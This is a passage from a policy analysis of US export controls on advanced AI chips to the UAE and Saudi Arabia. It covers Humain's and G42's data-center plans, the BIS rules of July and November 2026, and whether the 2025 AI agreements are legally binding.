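The 27,000 chips in the October plan are 4.5% of the 600,000 units, and its firmer first stage is 1%. If Humain received those 27,000 as well as all 18,000 chips from the May 2025 plan, the total would be 7.5%. The comparison is a little unfair to Humain, because the three years run until late 2028 and each newer chip does more work. Measured by power, the 84 MW is about 17% of the 500 MW that Nvidia and Humain first announced.

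The figure of 600,000 GPUs does fit Humain's building targets. The October plan implies about 3.1 kW per GPU, so 600,000 would need almost 1.9 GW. Humain is aiming for 1.7 GW of data center capacity in 2027, according to EnterpriseAM's *Aramco closes Humain stake* (2026). The figure therefore looks like an estimate of what Humain could use if it built everything on time, rather than a count of chips on order.

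Even the smaller plan may need more permission than Humain received in November 2025, when Commerce set a limit equivalent to 35,000 GB300s. If the first 6,000 Blackwell chips count as one GB300 each, 29,000 remain for the 21,000 Vera Rubin GPUs. The plan would then exceed the limit if each Vera Rubin GPU counted as more than about 1.4 GB300s, which is likely because Vera Rubin is a more powerful generation. Any chips Humain has already bought under the same authorisation would reduce the remaining allowance. The American client might obtain a separate licence for its own 50 MW, but that would also require a decision by BIS.

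### What is running and what is under construction

The clearest sign that Humain has working American hardware is an announcement by AMD, Cisco and Humain on August 31, 2026. They said a system based on AMD's Instinct MI355X chips was serving customers in Saudi Arabia and abroad, according to TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). The National's report does not give the system's chip count or power capacity. The partners said they were still on track for up to 1 GW by 2030, twice what AMD and Humain had announced in May 2025.

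AWS said the same day that by the end of 2026 it would open its Saudi cloud region, a group of data centers where businesses can run their software. AWS had announced the region in 2024, before Humain existed, so its opening should not count as a result of the 2025 agreements. It would still show that an American company can complete a large computing project in the kingdom.

Humain's most visible building project is at Oxagon, an industrial city in the Neom development on the Red Sea coast. MEED's *Humain and DataVolt start Oxagon data centre work* (2026) reports that Humain and DataVolt, the company that will own and operate the site, have begun building the first 100 MW of a planned 1.5 GW campus. Nebius, a cloud company based in the Netherlands, has signed a preliminary agreement to take up to half of that capacity.

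The timing at Oxagon is uncertain. Arab News' *Nebius becomes Humain's first customer for AI giga campus at Neom* reports that Nebius's share should open in phases from the fourth quarter of 2027, while CNA's *Saudi AI firms Humain, DataVolt partner for data center* reports that the facility should be available in 2028. Both could be right if only the first rooms open in 2027. CNA also reports that Neom has cut back its wider plans because of cost overruns and lower-than-expected oil prices, which is a reason for caution about the full 1.5 GW.

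Humain was still looking for a builder for another 100 MW site in Riyadh in October 2026, according to MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026). Contractors have won an estimated $200 million job on the first phase of a separate Riyadh data center for Humain and Center3, a subsidiary of the Saudi telecoms company STC.

| Project | What the companies announced | Position in late 2026 |
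|---|---|---|
| Nvidia and Humain | Up to 500 MW, starting with 18,000 chips; later up to 600,000 units | Plan for 27,000 GPUs and 84 MW, most of it awaiting final agreements |
| AMD, Cisco and Humain | Up to 1 GW by 2030 | First system running; size undisclosed |
| AWS and Humain | More than $5 billion; later up to 150,000 AI chips | No chip installations publicly confirmed; AWS's separate cloud region due by the end of 2026 |
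| xAI and Humain | 500 MW data center | No capacity publicly confirmed |
| DataVolt and Humain, Oxagon | 1.5 GW campus | First 100 MW under construction |
| Humain, Riyadh | 100 MW, with an option for 200 MW | Out to tender in October |

xAI may be the unnamed American client in Humain's October plan, but the companies have not said so. If it is, the first stage of their project would be a tenth of the 500 MW they announced.

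The first stage at Oxagon and the Riyadh tender total 200 MW, about 12% of Humain's 1.7 GW target for 2027. Humain has other sites and may rent space from other developers, so it could have more than 200 MW by then. But it was choosing a builder for a 100 MW site in October 2026, and it would have to move extraordinarily fast to reach 1.7 GW the following year. Its later targets are 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034.

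### Who pays for Humain

On November 1, 2026, Saudi Aramco, the state-controlled oil company, completed its purchase of a 49% stake in Humain for about $2.6 billion, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026). The Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, remains the majority owner with 51%. Aramco also plans to use Humain's services throughout its operations, so Humain gains a large customer as well as cash.

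A week later Humain signed loan agreements worth up to $667 million with Infra, the kingdom's National Infrastructure Fund. According to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), the money will pay for about 25 MW of GPUs and for power connections that could eventually serve 1 GW. The agreements cover up to a little over half of the $1.2 billion in a non-binding framework the two had announced earlier. According to EnterpriseAM, Humain is also seeking an initial $2.5 billion for a domestic data center fund, which still needed regulatory approval in October.

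These three sources would provide about $5.8 billion if Humain raised the full amount. MEED puts the building contract for the 100 MW Riyadh site at around $1 billion. At that price, 3 GW of data centers would cost about $30 billion, excluding chips. At Stargate UAE's cost of $30 billion per gigawatt, the total would be $90 billion. Humain won't have to pay all of this, since DataVolt will own Oxagon and some customers may supply their own equipment, but it needs much more money than it has raised.

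Humain's approach is to sign customers first and then use their contracts to attract loans and outside investors. Jesse Marks, who runs the consultancy Rihla Research & Advisory, gave EnterpriseAM two interpretations of the Aramco deal. Saudi Arabia might be coordinating its state companies to build a single AI industry, with PIF providing capital and Aramco providing energy and demand. Or Humain might be struggling to attract private money, in which case the deal mostly moves risk from one state institution to another.

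The evidence so far better fits the more cautious interpretation. PIF, Aramco and Infra belong to or answer to the Saudi state, and the agreement with Nebius is preliminary. The war with Iran makes private investors harder to attract. On October 10 a Houthi attack on Riyadh's airport killed at least 13 people, and Saudi Arabia then postponed the investment conference where Humain's chief executive, Tareq Amin, was due to speak.

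This way of raising money makes Humain sensitive to American licensing. A customer contract is useful to a lender only if Humain can obtain the chips to fulfil it, so a slowdown that stopped exports would threaten loans as well as construction. Much of the loss would fall on the Saudi state, which could complain directly to the White House. But private creditors would have less reason to panic if most of the money came from institutions the crown prince controls.

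### What Saudi Arabia pledged, and the permission it still needs

Saudi Arabia's main public promise to the United States is also to invest money. In November 2025 the crown prince raised the kingdom's $600 billion investment commitment to almost $1 trillion, nearly as much as its annual economic output. The White House said the money would go to American infrastructure, technology and industry, but its fact sheet includes no schedule and no minimum for AI data centers.

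The Emirati pledge is more closely tied to chips. When BIS eased its rules for the UAE in July 2026, it relied on a renewed Emirati promise of matching investments in American AI infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE*. Saudi Arabia does not appear to have accepted a similar condition. It could still slow its American investments if chip supplies stopped, but neither government has published a formula linking investment to chip supplies.

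The partners now differ most in export law. The July rule gave licence-free access to approved buyers in the UAE, including G42 and eight American companies. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists Amazon and xAI among the approved companies. No similar rule for Saudi Arabia seems to have followed by December 2026. Nvidia can therefore ship chips to an Amazon data center in Abu Dhabi without a licence but apparently needs one to ship the same chips to Amazon in Riyadh.

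BIS's November 2026 rule did not close this gap. It restored the licence requirement for the three country groups BIS used when it extended its chip controls to the Gulf in 2023. It also extended the requirement to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, with an exemption for buyers headquartered in the United States. Morrison Foerster describes that exemption as covering only the five added countries, which would leave American companies in Saudi Arabia without it.

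Humain's choice of customers can also affect its supply of chips. Under the November rule, exporters need a licence to supply a data center anywhere in the world if they know it provides more than a set amount of computing to companies with headquarters or parents in China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that BIS will presume an exporter knows this if the data center's operator can't or won't give enough information about its customers. Humain wants to sell computing worldwide, so it will have to show its American suppliers who is renting its chips.

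Saudi Arabia has so far tolerated being treated less favourably than the UAE. In the four months after the UAE gained licence-free access, Humain expanded its plans with Nvidia and Aramco completed its investment. Saudi officials may have complained in private, or they may expect to get a similar rule. But their conduct gives little reason to think they would treat every American restriction as a betrayal.

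The licence requirement also lets an administration slow supplies to Saudi Arabia more quietly than supplies to the UAE. BIS would have to change a published rule to end licence-free access for approved Emirati buyers, but it could hold back chips from Humain by taking longer over the next application. For some months, the Saudis might not be able to tell whether the delay was deliberate.

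## How the promises became export permissions, and when they expire

The UAE has already had to wonder whether the US was delaying licences deliberately. After Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi, the Commerce Department took six months to announce that G42 could buy its own advanced Nvidia chips, and another eight months to let it buy them without a licence. That exemption will expire on April 6, 2027 unless BIS acts.

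### From application to delivery

Nvidia, or a company that builds servers around its AI chips, sells the chips to a particular buyer, and until July 2026 such a sale to the Gulf needed a BIS licence.

The exporter first applies online, describing the chips, the buyer and the intended use. BIS estimates in the Federal Register that the application takes about half an hour to submit. The review takes much longer. BIS consults the Departments of State, War and Energy, and if they disagree, the dispute moves up through committees of senior officials and can reach the president. US export regulations allow 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, not counting time spent checking the buyer or waiting for assurances from a foreign government. A large order from a Gulf state company could easily require both.

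If BIS approves the sale, it can attach conditions to the licence. The licence permits the exporter to ship the chips but does not oblige it to, so the buyer still has to wait until Nvidia has them available. Mohammed Soliman, in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia* (2026), a memo for the Middle East Institute, urged Washington to define how long delivery should take after approval. He pointed out that a better generation of AI chips soon replaces the current one. Chips that arrive a year late are therefore worth less to the buyer.

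The May 2025 framework changed none of these steps. Reviewing officials learned from it what the president wanted, which matters a great deal in practice, but BIS still had to decide on each application.

### The delay of 2025

In July 2025, two months after the framework, the Wall Street Journal reported that the UAE's purchase of Nvidia chips was on hold because American officials feared that some would be smuggled to China. Part of the delay may have had nothing to do with the Gulf, since Reuters reported at the start of August that thousands of licence applications for exports around the world were stuck at BIS.

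By early October, the main obstacle seems to have been the UAE's unfinished investments in the United States. The Journal reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wanted the UAE to finalise them before the chips shipped. The governments' published promises did not make chip licences depend on those investments, but Lutnick could impose this condition because his department issued the licences.

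The delay frustrated Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and some senior administration officials, according to the Journal. Emirati officials do not appear to have complained in public, and neither government seems to have called the delay a broken promise. Emirati officials had little reason to complain, because the framework set no delivery date, the UAE had not yet done its part, and a public accusation would have antagonised the officials whose approval it needed.

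After the Iran war began in early 2026, the Emiratis privately lobbied the White House directly for a better export status, according to a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times as *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran*. They cited India, which gained trade benefits after the United States named it a Major Defense Partner in 2016. The UAE had held the same title since September 2024.

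The Emiratis' patience with the delay in 2025 is only weak evidence of how they would react to a slowdown, because they could end that delay by committing money, and apparently did. If Washington withheld chips because it considered frontier AI too dangerous, more investment would not address that concern.

### The first approvals

American companies, not G42, got the first licences. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that BIS had approved billions of dollars of Nvidia sales for use in the UAE, after the Emiratis made firm plans to invest a matching amount in the United States.

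Microsoft had received its licences in September, its president, Brad Smith, disclosed in November. They allowed it to ship GB300 chips with the combined computing power of 60,400 A100s, an Nvidia model from 2020. Microsoft had accumulated the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the country under the Biden administration, so the new licences would almost quadruple its capacity there. The actual number of chips is much smaller, because one GB300 does the work of several A100s.

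Microsoft's success is weak evidence of what the framework had achieved for Emirati companies. Microsoft already had an approved facility and a compliance record in the UAE, and its 2024 approval predated the framework. As an American company, it was also already subject to American courts and regulators, an assurance that G42 could not offer Washington.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy up to the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Soliman called this modest. G42's allotment was about a third of its annual share in the leaked draft of May 2025.

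Commerce said the approvals depended on both companies meeting "rigorous security and reporting requirements", but it did not publish the requirements. Soliman wanted Commerce to publish them, because chipmakers and data center operators cannot plan around rules they have not seen.

A licence for 35,000 chips does not oblige BIS to approve another 35,000, and within eight months of the approvals BIS had given the UAE a different mechanism that it did not extend to Saudi Arabia. Soliman's view of the approvals as the legal mechanism for a much larger build-out in both countries now looks too optimistic.

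Deliveries to the UAE remained slow after the approval, while G42 offered Washington more oversight. In February 2026, Jacob Helberg told a House committee that G42's proposed tracking system could give American policymakers "total transparency" about who was using its chips (Combs, 2026, *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*). He also said the UAE had worked to address American concerns about transactions involving China.

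### The rule of July 10, 2026

BIS then made it much easier to ship chips to the UAE. Its new rule took effect on July 10, 2026, four days before the Federal Register published it. The Export Control Reform Act let BIS skip the usual steps of proposing the change in advance and inviting comments. BIS justified the change by citing the UAE's status as a Major Defense Partner and its help in the Iran war.

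The rule removed the UAE from two groups of countries that raise concerns about weapons proliferation, D:3 (chemical and biological weapons) and D:4 (missiles). It moved the UAE to Country Group A:5, whose members get the most generous exceptions from US export licensing. The main benefit is Strategic Trade Authorization, an exception that lets exporters send certain military items, satellites and industrial equipment to approved recipients without individual licences, provided the exporters meet its conditions and keep records.

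When the UAE joined country group A:5, BIS kept its chip licence requirement for the UAE and exempted approved recipients. Otherwise, exporters could have sold chips to almost anyone there without a licence, because BIS had been enforcing the requirement only for certain countries outside A:5 and for companies with Chinese or similar parents. Latham & Watkins' *US Eases Export Controls for the UAE* also says that the change of country group does not by itself free AI chip exports.

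The approved recipients appear in a new list, Supplement No. 8 to part 740 of the export regulations. The table shows how the rule treats them and other buyers in the UAE.

| Buyer in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods under the new exception | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027, unless BIS gives notice |
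| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment company | No, but BIS intends to review applications favourably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | No, unless BIS adds them to the list | Not applicable |

A chip sale is licence-free only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list. Companies that only buy the chips along the way or handle the shipment don't have to be listed, the law firm Akin Gump explains, so a distributor can supply Microsoft's data center in Abu Dhabi without being approved itself.

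The wording is narrower for G42 than for the American companies. BIS approved all the subsidiaries of the eight American companies, but its entry for G42 names only one subsidiary, G42 Cloud Technology. Core42 has a separate entry. The G42 entry does not name Khazna, the G42 company developing Stargate UAE, so Khazna may need its own approval to receive chips itself, rather than house chips that belong to Core42 or OpenAI.

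The rule sets no limit on the number of chips. Until July, G42 could buy the equivalent of 35,000 GB300s. Since then it has been able to order as many as Nvidia will sell it, including the roughly 103,000 needed to fill the whole first phase of Stargate UAE. The rule is more generous than the leaked quota, at least until April.

BIS also gave up the ability to attach security and reporting conditions to licences for sales to listed companies. These companies can receive chips under the July rule without a licence, and the published text does not impose equivalent conditions on those sales. Similar obligations may survive in unpublished agreements or in G42's Regulated Technology Environment, but outsiders could not check them.

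The UAE's promise to match its data centers with American ones has a similar status. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) records that the UAE reaffirmed the promise, but the rule does not make any company's access depend on it. The announcement describes the May 2025 framework as "signed", which is further evidence of a fuller agreement behind the short joint text.

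Core42 is at least adding capacity in the United States. It is expanding its Lake Mariner site in New York from 18 MW to 60 MW and has leased 20 MW in Minneapolis, according to EnterpriseAM. The two sites would total 80 MW, equal to 40% of Stargate UAE's first phase or 8% of its full gigawatt.

### How other companies can join the list

Companies not on the list can ask BIS to add them. The commerce secretary must decide within 30 days, after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. BIS then has five days to tell the company and, if the request is approved, start adding it to the list. The 30-day deadline is shorter than the 90 days for an ordinary licence, and the rule does not require the Departments of War and Energy to take part.

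BIS promised to assess each application case by case on national security and foreign policy grounds, including the applicant's compliance record. That leaves the decision open, so an administration could meet every deadline and still refuse every applicant.

BIS gave MGX a separate assurance, writing in its explanation of the rule that it "intends to favorably review" licence applications for semiconductors and servers involving the company. MGX still needs licences. The assurance is not in the amended regulations, so BIS could presumably withdraw it without amending them.

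That sentence drew attention because of MGX's dealings with World Liberty Financial, a company linked to the president's family. MGX had used a digital currency issued by World Liberty to invest $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026), a CNBC article. Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Lutnick to testify about the rule. Sheikh Tahnoon, who controls G42, had also joined a $500 million deal for 49% of World Liberty days before Trump's second inauguration.

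The White House has denied any conflict of interest. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee that he had not discussed chips for the UAE with the Trump family or World Liberty executives. He called the July decision one of the administration's most significant achievements. Before the November 2026 elections, Democratic lawmakers said they would investigate the matter if they won control of Congress. A later administration that distrusted these deals could therefore have a reason unrelated to an AI slowdown for revising the rule.

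Other critics worried about security. Michael Sobolik of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, said that the UAE's help against Iran did not prove it could keep a data center secure. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the commentary "inaccurate" and argued that the decision would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Sobolik's distinction still seems right, because military cooperation shows whose side the UAE is on without showing who is using the chips.

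### The November rule

BIS tightened its chip controls again in November 2026. Holland & Knight list the UAE among the destinations with a new licence requirement, which has an exception for preapproved recipients.

For the UAE, this was probably more a new legal basis for an existing restriction than an additional restriction. In July, BIS had kept the licence requirement for the most powerful chips by continuing to enforce part of the AI Diffusion Rule, whose worldwide licence requirement was still in the regulations. When BIS removed that rule in November, it needed another legal basis for controlling sales to unapproved companies in the UAE. The buyers on the July list kept their exemption.

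The new control on data centers that serve Chinese companies could affect them more. It applies above 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so roughly 760 of these older chips would reach the limit. BIS had said in July that being on the approved list does not exempt a buyer from licence requirements based on how it uses the chips or whom it serves. G42 would therefore apparently need a licence to rent that much computing to a Chinese company.

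The control also covers chips already delivered. According to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a data center's owner or operator needs a licence if it later starts serving Chinese companies above the threshold. Data centers that were already doing so must get a licence by February 17, 2027, 90 days from November 19, or face restrictions on future exports. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about earlier deployments are open to challenge.

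BIS has begun to regulate what data centers abroad do with American chips after delivery. The November rule concerns Chinese customers, so it would not stop an approved Emirati company from training a large model for itself. But an administration planning a slowdown could try to write a similar rule about training, which might let it restrict the work it considered dangerous while still supplying chips for the Gulf's ordinary cloud services.

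BIS also warned that it might lower the export status of countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule. The UAE had joined Country Group A:5 only four months earlier.

### April 6, 2027

G42 and Core42 are the only companies on the July list whose approval has an end date, April 6, 2027. BIS wrote in its explanation of the rule that the two must apply to keep their status if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by then. But under the regulatory text, their authorisation expires automatically that day "absent subsequent notice by BIS", whether or not they have become U.S. companies.

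The difference could matter if G42 reorganised itself in March 2027. It would have met the condition in the explanation but would apparently still need BIS to issue a notice before the deadline. Its managers would be unwise to change the company's ownership without getting that assurance first.

Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* (2026) gives the deadline as April 10, but the published rule has April 6 both times the date appears. April 6 is 270 days after the rule took effect.

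BIS did not define a "U.S. company". Export-control specialists told EnterpriseAM that they had never seen such a demand in an export rule and did not know how G42 could meet it. G42 might only need to incorporate in an American state, or it might have to sell a majority stake to American investors or put its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. BIS's own rules suggest that it could also look at where G42 is headquartered. The other companies on the July list qualified as "U.S.-headquartered", and the November rule exempts certain buyers whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Under that test, where G42 was run from would matter more than who owned its shares.

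The specialists offered several explanations for the clause. Washington might want a way out if AI technology reached China, or something to trade for Emirati investment. It might also want a stake in G42, since the Trump administration had already acquired one in the chipmaker Intel.

The Journal reported in July, citing people familiar with the talks, that Emirati officials had indicated G42 planned to become an American company, majority-owned by US investors. BIS may simply have written the UAE's own proposal into the rule and given the country nine months to follow through. That would make the demand look less like a threat, although the deadline would put pressure on the UAE either way.

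In September 2026, Bloomberg reported that G42 had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to an American company, without naming a possible buyer. G42 told EnterpriseAM only that it already had substantial American ties and would comply with all applicable requirements. By early December, there appeared to be no public announcement of a sale or a BIS extension.

G42 has reasons to avoid becoming an American company. It sells "sovereign AI", which lets governments use its computers while keeping legal control of their data. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thinks US ownership would "fatally compromise" that offer, because American law enforcement can demand data from American companies wherever they store it. The Emirati leadership would also have to give up at least part of a company it created to make the country a force in AI.

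June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep G42's status without restructuring the company. This seems the most likely outcome, because BIS can renew the authorisation without deciding what counts as a US company. Another temporary extension would also let Washington ask for something else in return.

If the authorisation lapsed, G42 would again have to apply for a licence whenever it wanted more chips. The chips it had already received would stay in its data centers. Stargate UAE might be able to keep growing if only approved companies received and used the new chips, because OpenAI and Oracle have licence-free access with no end date. A lapse would hurt G42's own business much more than the American companies working alongside it.

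Selling G42 to American investors would also change the argument about a broken promise. If G42 had American owners and headquarters, a US limit on its training would look more like domestic regulation than an embargo on an Emirati company. The UAE could still object that it had given up control of G42 to secure chips and then lost them anyway.

### How much discretion Washington kept

Between May 2025 and July 2026, the United States gave the UAE increasing access to AI chips, but BIS kept the power to stop new deliveries. It can cut off G42 by waiting until April 6 has passed and then refusing or delaying the company's applications. It can hold up Humain by taking longer to decide on its next licence. Cutting off Microsoft or OpenAI in the UAE would require a published amendment, which would be harder to present as routine paperwork. BIS could still act quickly, since it made the July rule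 without asking for comments and put it into effect the same day.

The UAE accepted this arrangement knowing how it worked. It had waited through most of 2025, promised investment again and welcomed a rule that gave G42, its main AI company, nine months of access. Emirati officials could not convincingly claim that Washington had promised G42 unlimited chips forever. They could complain more convincingly if Washington cut off the American companies, whose approvals have no end date, or if the cutoff had nothing to do with the UAE's conduct.

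Washington has less control over chips already in the Gulf. The July rule lets buyers accumulate them as fast as Nvidia can deliver, and ending licence-free access would not bring them back. If the approved companies installed 500,000 GB300s before a slowdown began, the UAE would still have about a gigawatt of computing after exports stopped. An administration that wanted to limit training there would have to regulate how those chips are used or persuade their owners to cooperate. A later slowdown would therefore be harder to enforce in the Gulf, even though BIS could still stop new shipments.

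## Whether the agreements bind the United States in law

The United States probably has no legal duty to keep supplying AI chips to the UAE or Saudi Arabia. The texts the governments have published look like political promises, and American export law lets BIS withdraw permission for exports at any time. The main uncertainty is the longer document that Washington and Abu Dhabi may have signed in May 2025 and kept private.

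### Treaties, executive agreements and political promises

In American constitutional usage, a treaty is an agreement that the president makes with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present. Most agreements that bind the United States are instead executive agreements, which the president makes under a statute, an earlier treaty or his own constitutional powers. Internationally, they bind the country as fully as a treaty does. A non-binding instrument creates expectations but no legal duty. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2023) explains that if a government breaks such an instrument, the international rules on responsibility for breach do not apply.

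Bradley and colleagues collected more than three thousand American non-binding agreements, partly through freedom-of-information requests to over twenty federal agencies. They argue that such agreements increasingly overshadow binding ones. The number of treaties sent to the Senate fell from about 23 a year under Bill Clinton to about five under Barack Obama, and executive agreements fell from an average of 257 a year to 148.

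Presidents like non-binding agreements because they can make them on almost any subject without asking Congress. Until 2023 they also did not have to report or publish them. John Kerry, Obama's secretary of state, told Congress in 2015 that the nuclear agreement with Iran was not a treaty because getting one through the Senate had become "physically impossible". Making a promise of AI chips non-binding would therefore be routine, and the Gulf states could not infer from it that Washington took the promise lightly.

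Lawyers tell the types apart by asking whether both governments intended to be legally bound. Governments often leave this unstated, so lawyers usually look at the document's wording and form. Negotiators tend to write "shall" and set a date for entry into force when they want a binding agreement, and "will" or "intend" when they want to avoid a legal duty. Precise obligations also suggest a binding agreement, because a court could tell whether a party had met them.

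An agreement's title does not determine whether it is legally binding. In 1994 the International Court of Justice held that the minutes of a meeting bound Qatar and Bahrain, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never meant to make a legal agreement. He and his Qatari and Saudi counterparts had signed the minutes, which listed what the two states had accepted, and the court gave the signed text more weight than his later statement.

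### Applying the tests to the two agreements

The joint text of the UAE framework, from the US Department of Commerce, is almost certainly non-binding on its own. Some of its language might suggest a binding agreement, since the two governments "have agreed to establish" the partnership on the basis of "joint commitments". But the main American promise is only that the United States "will facilitate" cooperation, and the text has no signatures or clause on entry into force. A judge would also struggle to say how few chips would amount to a breach.

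The longer document, if it exists, might contain chip quantities and firmer wording, and nobody outside the two governments can rule out that it was meant to be binding. There is reason to doubt that it was, though. An American agency must consult the State Department and show its legal authority before concluding a binding agreement, according to GAO's *International Commitments* (2026), and this would have been a lot to complete in the few days when officials were still changing the terms.

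The other reason is that the president may lack the power to guarantee a supply of chips. The Constitution gives Congress authority over foreign commerce. In the Export Control Reform Act, Congress authorised the president to control exports, but did not tell him to assure any country of supply. Bradley and colleagues report that most commentators think agreements a president makes on his own authority must relate to his independent powers, such as recognising foreign governments and settling claims.

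The executive branch has taken a broader view in practice. It cited only the president's constitutional powers as authority for a binding agreement with Ukraine on a reconstruction investment fund and for economic agreements with several Indo-Pacific countries, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). An administration that wanted a binding agreement with the UAE could have tried the same argument.

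Emirati lawyers might also rely on the State Department's "ironclad" statement of March 2026. A government can sometimes bind itself through a public declaration. In 1974 the International Court of Justice held France to its announcements that it would stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. But the declaration must be clear and specific, and the government must have meant to be bound by it. The March statement didn't specify a quantity of chips or a duration. There is also no obvious court to hear the case, because the United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court's jurisdiction in the 1980s.

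The Saudi partnership looks more like a formal agreement because Rubio and Prince Faisal signed it, but the published wording is weak. Argaam's *Saudi Arabia, US sign strategic AI partnership* (2025) quotes a "firm commitment" to advance innovation and technological progress, and the ministers said only that the partnership "encompasses" the supply of semiconductors.

The White House called the AI agreement with Saudi Arabia a memorandum of understanding, a title that American officials commonly give to non-binding instruments, although some memorandums do bind. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Strengthening the U.S. – Saudi Arabia Partnership* uses the same term. It describes the nuclear cooperation agreement that the two countries were preparing as "a legally binding framework" that needs Congress's approval, but makes no such claim about the AI memorandum.

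The two governments also announced a tax agreement during that visit, and its text shows how they write binding agreements. In the Treasury Department's *Exchange of Information on Tax Matters* (2026), they "have agreed as follows", and under the first article their tax authorities "shall provide assistance" to each other. The United States even has an executive agreement with Saudi Arabia on motor vehicle safety standards. The AI partnership is therefore probably non-binding, but only its unpublished text could confirm that.

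### What the State Department had to disclose

Congress has tried to stop presidents from keeping agreements like these private. The Case-Zablocki Act of 1972 required the State Department to send Congress the text of executive agreements. In 2022 Congress extended the law to "qualifying non-binding instruments", those that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect US foreign policy. The department must now report both kinds every month and publish most of the texts within 120 days after they take effect.

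Both Gulf agreements seem to qualify. Under the department's regulation, the factors include whether an instrument is important to relations with another country and whether it interests Congress or the public. The regulation, *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (eCFR, 2023), covers every agency that negotiates such agreements, so it would not matter that the Commerce Department took the lead with the UAE. But the government can withhold classified texts from the public, and instruments made under the authority of the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies fall outside the non-binding category.

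The State Department reports binding agreements and non-binding instruments separately, so a listing would be better evidence of legal status than the wording of a press release. The Saudi partnership was due in the list for December 2025. It is not among the 12 non-binding instruments in the following month's list, the State Department's *Information described in 1 USC 112b(a)(1)(A)(iii) and (B)(iii)* (2026), so it was not reported there a month late, but it may have been reported on time in December. The UAE framework was due in June 2025, and it has no confirmed listing either.

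Even if an agreement were confirmed missing from the State Department's published records, that would prove little about whether it is binding, because the department often publishes late. GAO found that the department reported 90 of 311 agreements and instruments late between October 2023 and March 2025, and that it missed the 120-day publication deadline about half the time. The texts and their legal justifications were spread over four web pages and could not be searched together. An arrangement with the UAE's nuclear regulator took effect in September 2025 but did not appear in the department's list of binding agreements until April 2026.

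Congress has a simpler way to find out what the administration promised. If the chair or senior minority member of the Senate or House foreign affairs committee asks in writing about a non-binding instrument, the law requires the administration to report it, whatever its importance. The senior Democrat on the Senate committee requested the text of an arrangement with El Salvador on detaining deportees this way in April 2025, and the administration then submitted the diplomatic notes. A similar letter could lead the administration to disclose a written AI agreement with the UAE.

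Such a letter might not uncover an oral promise. The Case-Zablocki Act requires officials to write down binding oral agreements, but the Congressional Research Service notes that the Act appears not to require this for non-binding ones. If an American official told Sheikh Tahnoon in a meeting that the chips would keep coming, Emirati officials could remember the assurance for years without Congress learning of it.

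### How BIS can take permission back

Export permission under American law is easy to withdraw. BIS could end the UAE's licence-free access as quickly as it granted it, using the same Export Control Reform Act exemption from ordinary rulemaking.

BIS does not need a new rule to change or withdraw an individual licence. Its regulations let it revise, suspend or revoke any export licence without notice, along with the licence exceptions that let exporters ship without one. The exporter can appeal to the under secretary who runs BIS, but not against changes to the regulations themselves, so a company removed from the approved list would have to ask BIS to put it back.

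In explaining the July rule, BIS described licence-free access as "consistent with" the May 2025 framework. The UAE might cite this phrase, but it appears in the introductory explanation published in the Federal Register and does not make the framework part of American law. The amended regulations do not require BIS to keep any company on the list for as long as the partnership lasts.

Courts can do little about these decisions. The Export Control Reform Act excludes BIS's export-control work from the judicial review provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, which companies normally use to challenge arbitrary decisions by federal agencies. The act directs the president to consider the effect on the American economy and to use controls only as far as necessary for national security or foreign policy. A company could cite those limits in a complaint, but it would have trouble finding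 a court willing to enforce them.

In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend BIS's decision to put Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, on a trade blacklist. The company had to show that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its legal powers, which is much harder than showing that its decision was unreasonable. If BIS restricted chip exports as part of an AI slowdown and justified this on national security grounds, the restrictions would probably pass the same test. Limits on training inside the United States would need some other legal basis.

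Constitutional claims are possible but look weak. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution, which would make it difficult for G42 to sue over chips bound for Abu Dhabi. Microsoft has constitutional rights and could claim compensation for the loss of its property. However, in *Mitchell Arms v. United States* (1993), a federal appeals court rejected such a claim from a company after the government revoked its permits to import rifles. The court reasoned that the company had chosen a heavily regulated business, and that its hope of selling the rifles in the United States was not property the government had to pay for. A court could easily apply the same reasoning to AI chips.

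### The lost protection for existing contracts

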